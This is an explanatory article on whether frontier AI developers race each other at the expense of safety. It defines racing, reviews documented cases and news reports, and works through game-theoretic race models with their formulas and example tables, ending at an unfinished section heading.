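# Racing between frontier AI developers: the documented cases and whether they fit the predictions of race models

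## What counts as a race between AI developers

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They sell similar products to the same customers and recruit from the same small pool of researchers, so each has reasons to release its next model before the others do. Many people inside and outside these companies fear that the rivalry leads them to test less and release sooner than is wise. Economists and other theorists have formalized this fear in race models, which are mathematical models in which competitors gain by being first and can move faster by taking less care. These models predict when a developer will cut safety and when it will hold back.

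In everyday talk, people use "the AI race" to mean ordinary competition, racing and arms races, so checking the predictions of race models against what companies did requires distinguishing the three.

### Competition, racing and arms races

Developers compete when they want the same customers, researchers or investors. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a technological race as a special case of competition in which the first company to develop a technology gets the largest reward, the second gets less, and the third less again. A race can also continue indefinitely as a contest to stay ahead. The paper's argument applies to this kind of race too, provided that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and the first developer's lead in capability over the second has not become entrenched.

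Whether being first in AI brings such large rewards is an open question. Latecomers can learn from the front-runner's research without paying for it, as Askell and colleagues concede. Arbel and Tokson go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), arguing that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up often speeds up the others too. If they are right, a developer has less to gain from hurrying than the word "race" suggests, though it may still hurry if its managers believe otherwise.

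A developer is racing when it moves faster, or takes less care, than it would if rivals were absent or bound by the same rule. For example, a company is racing if it would gladly spend three more months on tests if every rival had to do the same, but releases now because they don't. This is true even if its managers dislike what they are doing. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described roughly this position in a petition of July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single laboratory from slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better for itself by not holding back.

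Strictly speaking, an arms race is between states. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more nations, driven by their military rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Military AI fell far short of that when Scharre wrote. He cites an estimate of $5 billion for American defence research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. That figure is now old, but even then private companies made most of the investment in AI, and most of their money did not go into weapons. A contest between two such companies is therefore not an arms race in Wallace's sense, however much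 they spend.

Politicians use the term more freely. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers and industry leaders have increasingly invoked an arms race with foreign powers since 2022 to argue against regulation at home. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished such talk from an actual race, and one can exist without the other. For example, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find the race narrative well established in the United States but judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

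### Fierce competition without falling safety

Air travel shows that companies can compete hard without becoming more dangerous. Until 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, suppressed price competition between American airlines. When the government lifted those controls, many people worried that airlines would save money on maintenance and training. Rose (1991) found in *Fear of Flying?* that accident rates after 1978 stayed close to their earlier downward trend. Airlines had 54 percent fewer accidents per million departures in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before. Accidents that began with equipment failure, which poor maintenance would be expected to increase, fell even more steeply. Flying has continued to get safer since then. MIT News reports a worldwide risk of one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000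 in 1968–1977.

If an AI developer spends less time on a precaution, that alone is weak evidence that it has become less safe. Rose's review found that after deregulation, airlines left longer intervals between workshop visits for their jet engines, but the probability of an engine shutdown did not change. Rose suggests that the airlines may have found more efficient ways to maintain the engines.

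Some carriers did worse than others. Passengers on a group of 19 new carriers faced a fatality risk of about 1 in 870,000 flights, against 1 in 7.4 million for all domestic jet passengers, although the new carriers' figure rests on only three fatal accidents. Rose found that carriers with lower profits also tended to have more accidents the following year, mainly among small and mid-sized airlines. She offers three possible reasons why low profits affected the largest airlines less: the public may know more about their safety, they may find it easier to raise money, and federal inspectors may watch them more closely.

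Those reasons resemble Askell and colleagues' general explanation of why drug makers, who also profit from reaching the market early, do not all race to the bottom on safety. In established industries, regulators, courts and customers make a company pay for much of the harm its failures cause, which keeps its precautions above some minimum. Companies then compete on price or quality, and a price war can benefit the public even when it hurts the companies.

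Askell and colleagues thought competition could push safety lower in AI than in other industries. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and developers also have trouble measuring it. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. When they wrote, in 2019, there was little regulation aimed at AI. Under these conditions, a company that takes less care may gain time while others bear much of the risk, which is the situation race models describe.

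### The competitors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Google started its own research team, Google Brain, in California in 2011. Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in funding commitments. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and promised to share its patents and encourage its researchers to publish. Its competitors also commonly published their research at the time. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its models on that design. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic.

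On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in conversation, as a free "research preview" meant to gather feedback from users (OpenAI, 2022). According to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), it soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, and Google was among the companies that had to respond. In April 2023 Google merged its two laboratories into Google DeepMind. Musk, who had left OpenAI years earlier, founded xAI that year.

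The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this type, o1, only four months earlier.

The stakes have grown a good deal since the non-profit beginnings. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, at valuations that could reach trillions of dollars.

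### What a developer can cut

Race models usually represent a developer's care about safety as a single quantity, the safety level, that the developer chooses. Inside a company, that care consists of many kinds of work, and managers can reduce one kind without reducing the others.

| Safety work | What it consists of | What a developer gains by cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | The days, weeks or months in which staff probe a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release | An earlier release |
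| Outside testers | Early access for independent specialists or government institutes | No waiting for their results, and fewer awkward findings |
| System cards (also called model cards) | The document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release | Staff time, and less disclosure to rivals and critics |
| Safeguards | Training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and filters that block them | Lower running costs and fewer refusals that annoy customers |
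| Security | Protection of the model against theft, and barriers that keep it inside its test environment | Fewer obstacles for engineers |
| Research staff | People who study how models fail and how to control them | More people for work on capability |
| Computing power | Chips reserved for safety research and testing | More chips for training the next model |

Askell and colleagues add two forms of care that are harder to put in a table: willingness to delay a release until there is enough evidence that the system is safe, and willingness to abandon a project that cannot meet the standard. A company that does either can fall behind its competitors.

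Safeguards also have drawbacks when they work as intended. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. When a developer loosens such a safeguard, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is responding to a rival whose model refuses less or correcting a real fault.

Some of these cuts are publicly visible. Anyone can see that a system card is missing or late, and outside testers sometimes say how long they had to test a model. How a company divides staff and chips between safety and capability is much harder to observe, because outsiders seldom learn of it unless the company or an employee discloses it.

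### Three links

A case counts as racing in the models' sense only if the evidence supports three claims:

1. A rival's move put pressure on the developer.
2. The developer took less care than it otherwise would have.
3. The pressure caused the reduction in care.

The rival may release a product, be rumoured to be about to release one, or take customers or staff from the developer. The move can also be one the developer only expects. This pressure is the easiest part to document, because executives and employees speak about it openly and product announcements are dated.

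Judging whether a developer took less care because of a rival means comparing its conduct with what it would have done without the rival, which nobody observed. The usual substitutes, all imperfect, are its earlier practice, its written promises or the conduct of similar companies. For example, a developer may test for fewer weeks than it did a year ago because its staff have automated the tests, much as the airlines managed with fewer workshop visits. A company that hurries without taking less care may be racing in the loose sense, but it has not made the trade between speed and safety that is central to the race models.

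Even a proven cut in care may have nothing to do with a rival. Scharre recounts that "schedule pressures" led the programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors, to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, and that the same effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme manager spoke of a funding deadline, and nothing in the account suggests that a competing aircraft played a part. Wallace similarly excluded spending growth with domestic causes from his definition of an arms race.

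An AI company might also take less care for reasons unrelated to a rival, such as being short of money, having promised investors a date, or sincerely believing the model is harmless. Good evidence that the rival was the cause would be an internal message in which managers cite the rival as their reason for shortening a test, or a consistent pattern of the developer taking less care when a competitor gets close and becoming careful again when the competitor falls behind.

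Many well-known stories about AI companies document only the first link, the pressure from a rival. The petition of July 2026 is one example. It is strong testimony from people in a position to know, but it describes pressure in general and does not identify any shortened test or dropped safeguard. Another example is from September 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously difficult mathematics questions. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI began the experiment after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved one. The rumours explain why OpenAI started when it did, but they don't show whether it took less care over the experiment.

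## Models in which each developer chooses its safety level once

Race models help us judge whether a rival made a developer take less care, because they show how a rival changes the developer's incentives. In the simplest ones, each competitor picks a safety level once, without seeing what the others pick, and the race then plays out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model of this type that later authors have reused and extended.

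### A race with one winner

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent and resources. Chance decides it: every value between 0 and μ is equally likely, and one team's value has no bearing on another's. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so

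score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and from then on only that team's safety level, s, matters. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

The number μ measures how much ability matters relative to skipping precautions. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. When μ is 2, that gain is half the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, so a weak team that drops its precautions has a real chance of winning. The gain is a tenth of the gap when μ is 10, and dropping precautions then seldom changes who wins.

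A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies and gives two reasons why enmity might be well below 1. Being first may bring only a modest advantage, and a disaster might damage the wider economy that every firm depends on.

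Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. They suggest that real teams could reach one gradually, with each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

### What the teams know

**No information.** In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams in this case choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

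Now let one team lower its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing gains it se. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε × se/μ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. In equilibrium benefit and cost balance:

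se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), capped at 1

**Private information.** Next, suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. More capable teams still end up with higher scores, so a team wins if all n − 1 others are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The team again weighs a better chance of winning against a more dangerous victory. There is one complication. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, which packs the scores more closely together than the capabilities, so a small cut overtakes more rivals. If s′ is the extra care that goes with one more unit of capability, the balance is

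s × e(n − 1) / (x(1 − s′)) = 1

and a straight line solves it:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1

Weak teams take the least care. They will probably lose, so the harm they would do by winning carelessly weighs little in their calculation.

**Public information.** Finally, suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. Only the top two teams matter now. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, and let the leader choose safety s. The runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, and s − Δ is then about what victory is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to attack as long as s − Δ is no larger than s(1 − e), which means as long as s is no larger than Δ/e. The leader takes as much care as it can without inviting the attack:

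leader's safety = Δ/e, capped at 1

For example, at full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent.

The next table shows the probability of disaster these formulas give for μ = 2, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
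|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Lower enmity never raises the risk, and in most of these cases it lowers it considerably. The model's useful results are the comparisons between cells. The absolute numbers mean little, because μ = 2 is an arbitrary choice and nobody can measure a company's enmity from its accounts.

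### Why knowing more makes the race more dangerous

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team that doesn't know its own capability has to choose a safety level that suits an average team. Once it learns its capability, it can adjust that level, and the adjustment is mostly downward. In the two rows with full enmity, a team with the highest possible capability takes exactly as much care as every team did before learning its capability, and all weaker teams take less.

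Knowing rivals' capabilities creates a different danger, because a leader that sees a rival just behind it drops nearly all precautions. A leader that sees a wide gap can be more careful, but this doesn't offset the risk from close races, because a safety level cannot exceed 1. With two teams at full enmity, the lead exceeds 1 a quarter of the time, and the part above 1 adds no safety.

The predictions for private and public information differ most when μ is large. With private information, only weak teams take risks, so a dangerous victory requires every team to be weak, and its probability falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. That probability falls much more slowly with public information, in proportion to 1/μ, because a dangerous victory only requires the second team to be close to the first.

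When both μ and enmity are low, private information can instead be riskier than public information. With five teams, enmity 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 0.72 with private information and 0.67 with public information. Armstrong and colleagues would therefore encourage teams to share knowledge in some races and keep it secret in others. They add that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need.

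### Whether more competitors raise the risk

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. In the no-information case, a team that cuts its safety level by ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε/n, where n is the number of teams. This added risk shrinks as rivals join because the team is less likely to win, and its cut matters only if it does. With public information, extra teams reduce the leader's average lead over the second team. At μ = 2, that lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

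Under private information, however, adding teams can make the race safer. The winner is then dangerous only if its capability is low, which is less likely for the best of five teams than for the better of two. When capability matters enough, this effect makes the five-team race the safer one. At enmity 0.5, that happens once μ exceeds about 3.8. At μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

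*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite result more generally on the number of competitors. In its model, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. All players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, recklessness is highest with two players and falls as more join.

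The two models differ on how the number of competitors affects safety because they assume the danger comes from different teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careless team does harm only if it wins. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player endangers everyone even if it loses, so more rivals barely reduce a player's concern about its own recklessness. They do reduce what it gains from loosening its restrictions, because one small step is less likely to decide a contest among many players. The predicted effect of the number of frontier developers on safety therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the first system or the least safe one.

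### Races that luck can decide

In both the private and the public case above, the team with the highest score is certain to win. Research is less orderly than that, and a weaker team may hit on the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up, for two states that race to build a dangerous military technology, and let luck play a part. If the two scores are a and b, the first state wins with probability

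exp(ma) / (exp(ma) + exp(mb))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a coin toss. A score that is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1 and 88 percent of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the original model returns.

When luck matters a lot, cutting a precaution barely raises a state's chance of winning, so the states keep their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, with no information or private information, risk rises with decisiveness whenever there is any risk. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in a fully decisive race than in one that luck alone decides.

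Their main result is that learning a rival's capability can make a race either safer or more dangerous. A state that discovers it is far behind may stop taking desperate risks, but two states that discover they are level both cut safety deeply. In highly decisive races the second effect is stronger, so public information is more dangerous than secrecy. The reverse holds in less decisive races. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, the switch comes at about m = 6. As in the earlier model, a race is never riskier when states don't know their own capability than when each privately knows its own.

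This makes Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information less general than it looked. Whether published test scores and early announcements make AI developers more careless depends on whether a small technical lead settles who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that this decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest inferring it from how quick and certain competitors expect progress to be. That would imply that rivals take more care early on, when nobody knows what will work, and less as they near the goal. Unfounded hype could also do harm by persuading competitors that the race is more decisive than it is.

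### Companies that divide a budget

In the models described so far, each team's resources are outside its control. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, instead lets each firm divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while putting them into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival.

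If more firms divide the same total industry resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. This effect of adding competitors agrees with the usual case in Armstrong and colleagues' model but contradicts Polborn's own earlier model.

The paper also identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, they expect to benefit from AGI. In an account of the paper by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so while the others are racing it may as well try to win.

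Suppose, using invented numbers, that five firms have equal chances of winning a race, the winner gains 100 if all goes well, and a disaster costs every firm 200, including any that dropped out. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, each firm can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 200, which is −24. If one firm drops out and the chance of disaster falls to 18 percent, that firm can expect −0.18 × 200, which is −36. So it stays in, although all five would be better off at zero if nobody built the technology. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of when to deploy. In that model, the same catastrophe enters every player's payoff, so it cancels out of their decisions, and making it worse does not deter anyone.

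A firm in this position would welcome a rule that slowed everyone, which is the condition in the definition of racing. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that company leaders who call for regulation while spending billions on development may be sincere, even if public spirit isn't their motive, because common limits would relieve them of the pressure to give up safety.

A single firm can also slow the others by credibly committing to caution. Its rivals then have less to fear from taking their time, and all the firms may gain. If rivals suspect that the firm will drop its promise as soon as they slow down, they have no reason to be cautious in return.

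Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms put some of them into safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power, a popular proposal for slowing AI, could then increase the risk by leaving less for safety. With many firms, more resources make a disaster more likely, so the case for limits is stronger. Dziuda suggests that governments could keep the number of competitors low and support those that remain. The paper also describes a possible benefit of a public AI project that puts safety before speed, partly because it could lead private firms to be more cautious.

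### What the results depend on

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot change it. A team therefore cannot reciprocate a rival's restraint or respond to finding out partway through that it has fallen behind. Models with repeated moves, covered in the next section, can give different results, including on how a lead affects safety. In the one-choice race with public information, a longer lead always makes the race safer or leaves it as safe as before. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a dynamic model of rival states, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

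The original model also has a single winner, whose system is the only one that can cause a disaster. In practice, several companies sell advanced models at the same time, and a runner-up's product can do harm too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the risk rises when the loser's precautions also count, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care. In the safest case in the table above, with two teams, full enmity and no information, their formula lowers each team's safety level from 1 to 0.5 if winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety. The chance of disaster then rises from zero to one half.

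If a race has no single winner, companies may also have a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, but that they may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. So a developer that releases late may be waiting to learn from others' mistakes, though to outsiders this could look like caution.

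The most contestable assumption, expressed by the minus sign in c − s, is that every precaution slows the developer down. Much safety work also improves the product. Customers want a model that follows instructions, does not invent facts and keeps their data private, and a company that skimps on these things may lose business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI companies' investment in safety is hard to separate from their investment in quality, so fierce competition should encourage spending to prevent many kinds of accident.

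The objection fits easily into the original model. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k units instead of 1, because safety also improves quality. The no-information formula becomes s = μ/(enk). With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 0.60 if k = 1 and 0.20 if k = 0.5. If the gain in quality offsets or exceeds the loss, k is zero or less, every team chooses complete safety, and there is no race to the bottom. Lowering k has the same effect as raising μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* likewise interprets a higher μ as firms sacrificing a smaller share of their score for a given level of safety.

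No single k will describe a real company, however. It may be close to zero for reliability but is probably close to 1 for a month of testing whether a model can help make biological weapons, since few customers would notice if the company skipped those tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction. It argues that companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks even though other safety work has commercial value, and cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. If that is right, a developer can make its products more reliable every year and still be racing, and the racing would show up in the precautions that customers never see.

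## Models in which developers watch each other and can stop

When developers can change course during a race, one may take care because it expects a rival to respond with care, or stop because it expects the rival to stop too. The amount of restraint depends heavily on what each developer can find out about the others.

### Safe and unsafe rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race as a series of development rounds. In each round a player either follows safety precautions, at a cost c, or skips them, which is free and makes the player s times as fast. A player that is always safe needs W rounds to finish, and one that is always unsafe needs W/s. Every round brings a small benefit b from product sales, and the first player to finish wins a large prize B.

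If a player is unsafe in a round, others may find out, and the player then earns nothing from that round. Unsafe play may also lead to a disaster that wipes out all the player's gains. The probability of disaster is p for a player that is unsafe throughout and p/2 for one that is unsafe half the time.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some follow a conditional strategy in which they start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

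In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits of any single round. Two safe players share the prize over W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe players finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off safe if

1 > s(1 − p), so p > 1 − 1/s

Whether safe play spreads also depends on what happens when a safe player meets an unsafe one, because the unsafe player then takes the whole prize. Safe play spreads if it earns more on average against an even mix of both kinds:

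B/(2W) + 0 > (1 − p)(sB/W + sB/(2W)), so p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, players become safe without outside pressure. Below 0.33, they become unsafe and earn more that way. In between, they would all do better if all were safe, but imitation makes them all unsafe. This dilemma zone grows with the number of players, since one unsafe player can beat a group of safe ones.

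Copying the rival does not help in a short race. The copier falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so the unsafe player still wins the prize. In a long race, where the prize is so distant that each round's benefits matter more, safe players and copiers do much better. Copying beats unconditional safety when unsafe conduct is rarely detected, but does worse when unsafe conduct is often detected. Developers who think a decisive breakthrough is near should therefore respond less to a rival's good behaviour than developers who expect to sell products for many years.

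Han and colleagues also argue that regulators should leave unsafe play alone where the risk is low, and should sometimes encourage it in long races. This advice depends on measuring welfare by the competitors' average payoff, which leaves out harm to people outside the race.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reruns the race model with players who compete only with their neighbours in a network. The results changed little on a regular grid, but unsafe play became much rarer when a few players had many competitors and most had few. This is a weak reason for optimism about frontier AI, because its handful of developers all compete with one another, much as in the original model.

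### Why a firm may stop only if its rival stops

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can quit the race, unlike the players in the simulations above, who can only slow down. Both firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and stopping is final. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

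In their simplest example, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The hazard is λ, and firms discount future profits at rate r. If λ is below α, progress is worth the risk and a firm carries on whatever its rival does. If λ is above α, its best choice can depend on the rival. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1, the formulas give these payoffs, as multiples of the firm's current profit per unit of time:

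| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops now | 10 | 0.74 |
| Firm never stops | 1.67 | 1.18 |

A firm whose rival stops does far better by stopping too. If it stops alone, it still lives with the hazard and also loses business, so it would rather race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Each firm here is willing to stop but needs assurance that the other will too. Fudenberg and Koh point to a public exchange in January 2026 in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favoured a pause on condition that every competitor paused.

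If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, each can easily be assured that the other will stop too. In every equilibrium, both firms have stopped by the level of technology at which the hazard first outweighs what a firm would gain by advancing alone. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too rather than continue alone. The argument extends to more than two firms. Competing firms still advance the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further.

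### Slow news and low trust

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay the firm that stopped loses ground and the hazard continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing and disaster is certain to arrive eventually. In the example this happens when the average delay exceeds

(λ − α + β)/(rα) = 15 units of time

News has to travel very slowly to rule out stopping first, because two firms that keep racing can expect disaster after about one unit. Even then, there are equilibria in which both firms stop. With quicker news, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium in the example, though both firms may hold out for a while because each would like the other to stop first. If news travels fast enough, their overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

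Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops. In the example with an average delay of two units, their formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster if firms put the chance that a rival is rational below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together or race forever. Above 17 percent, a firm can gain by stopping first, and at 50 percent, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth so much more than racing in this example.

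When trust is in the middle range, faster news can keep firms from stopping. If firms put the chance that their rival is rational at 10 percent and the average delay is 2 units, they can agree on a date and stop together. If the delay falls to 1.25 units, each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the rival has really stopped, so both prefer to wait and neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.8 units.

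These results assume that the danger ends when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh also sketch the case in which the hazard stays at the level the technology has reached. A firm then weighs its gain from advancing against the growth of the hazard rather than its level. Firms that already face a severe but steady danger have less to lose by advancing, so they race for longer.

### Firms that can pause and resume

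Stopping for good is an extreme form of restraint that no frontier developer proposes. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a steady speed g that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap grows, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

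Fudenberg and Koh compare two rules. Under the racing rule, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing rule, a leader above the threshold pauses, and a leader exactly on the threshold advances only as fast as safety does. The follower keeps racing until it catches up with the leader. After that, both firms wait for safety if necessary and advance along the threshold together.

Under this rule for restraint, the follower races while the leader pauses. Only the leader's capability determines the hazard, so the follower adds no danger by catching up. Catching up quickly also shortens the leader's wait, and if the follower were slower, the leader would have less reason to pause at all. A leader far above the threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety would take too long and expose it to too much danger. Nearer the threshold, the leader sometimes races briefly before pausing.

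Which rule can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing hazard. With α and β as before:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | Example: α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing both possible | 0.5 to 1 |
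| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower boundary comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace. The racers advance faster by 1 − g, and each unit of joint progress raises both firms' profits at the net rate α − β. If the hazard is smaller than this gain, both firms do better by racing, and no agreement to pace would last. The upper boundary concerns a firm whose rival races regardless. By slowing down, the firm gives up the full α on each unit of progress. If the hazard is larger than even this loss, the firm gains by slowing for a while on its own, so it cannot be an equilibrium for both firms to race.

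In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Suppose r = 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9. If two level firms both pace forever, each gets 0.40 times its initial profit flow, compared with about 0.34 if both race. But a leader facing a rival that never slows gets 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. This part of the theory is hard to refute because it is consistent with both racing and restraint by the same firms facing the same danger.

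Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps mainly because it lets firms that pace grow almost as quickly as firms that race.

### Hidden internal models

Developers use models internally before the public or their rivals see them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by keeping each advance hidden for a fixed lag, L, after which the firm deploys it, starts to earn from it and reveals it to the rival. A firm that secretly breaks an agreement to pace can build a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond, and the rival cannot win that lead back by racing.

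Firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag if the effective hazard is low, but they can at every lag if it is high enough. In the middle range, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, that maximum is about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09 of that time. A modest amount of secrecy can thus undo an agreement that both firms would prefer to keep, especially when the hazard is only moderately high.

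Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy it. They suggest an evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

### One firm's restraint against a common rule

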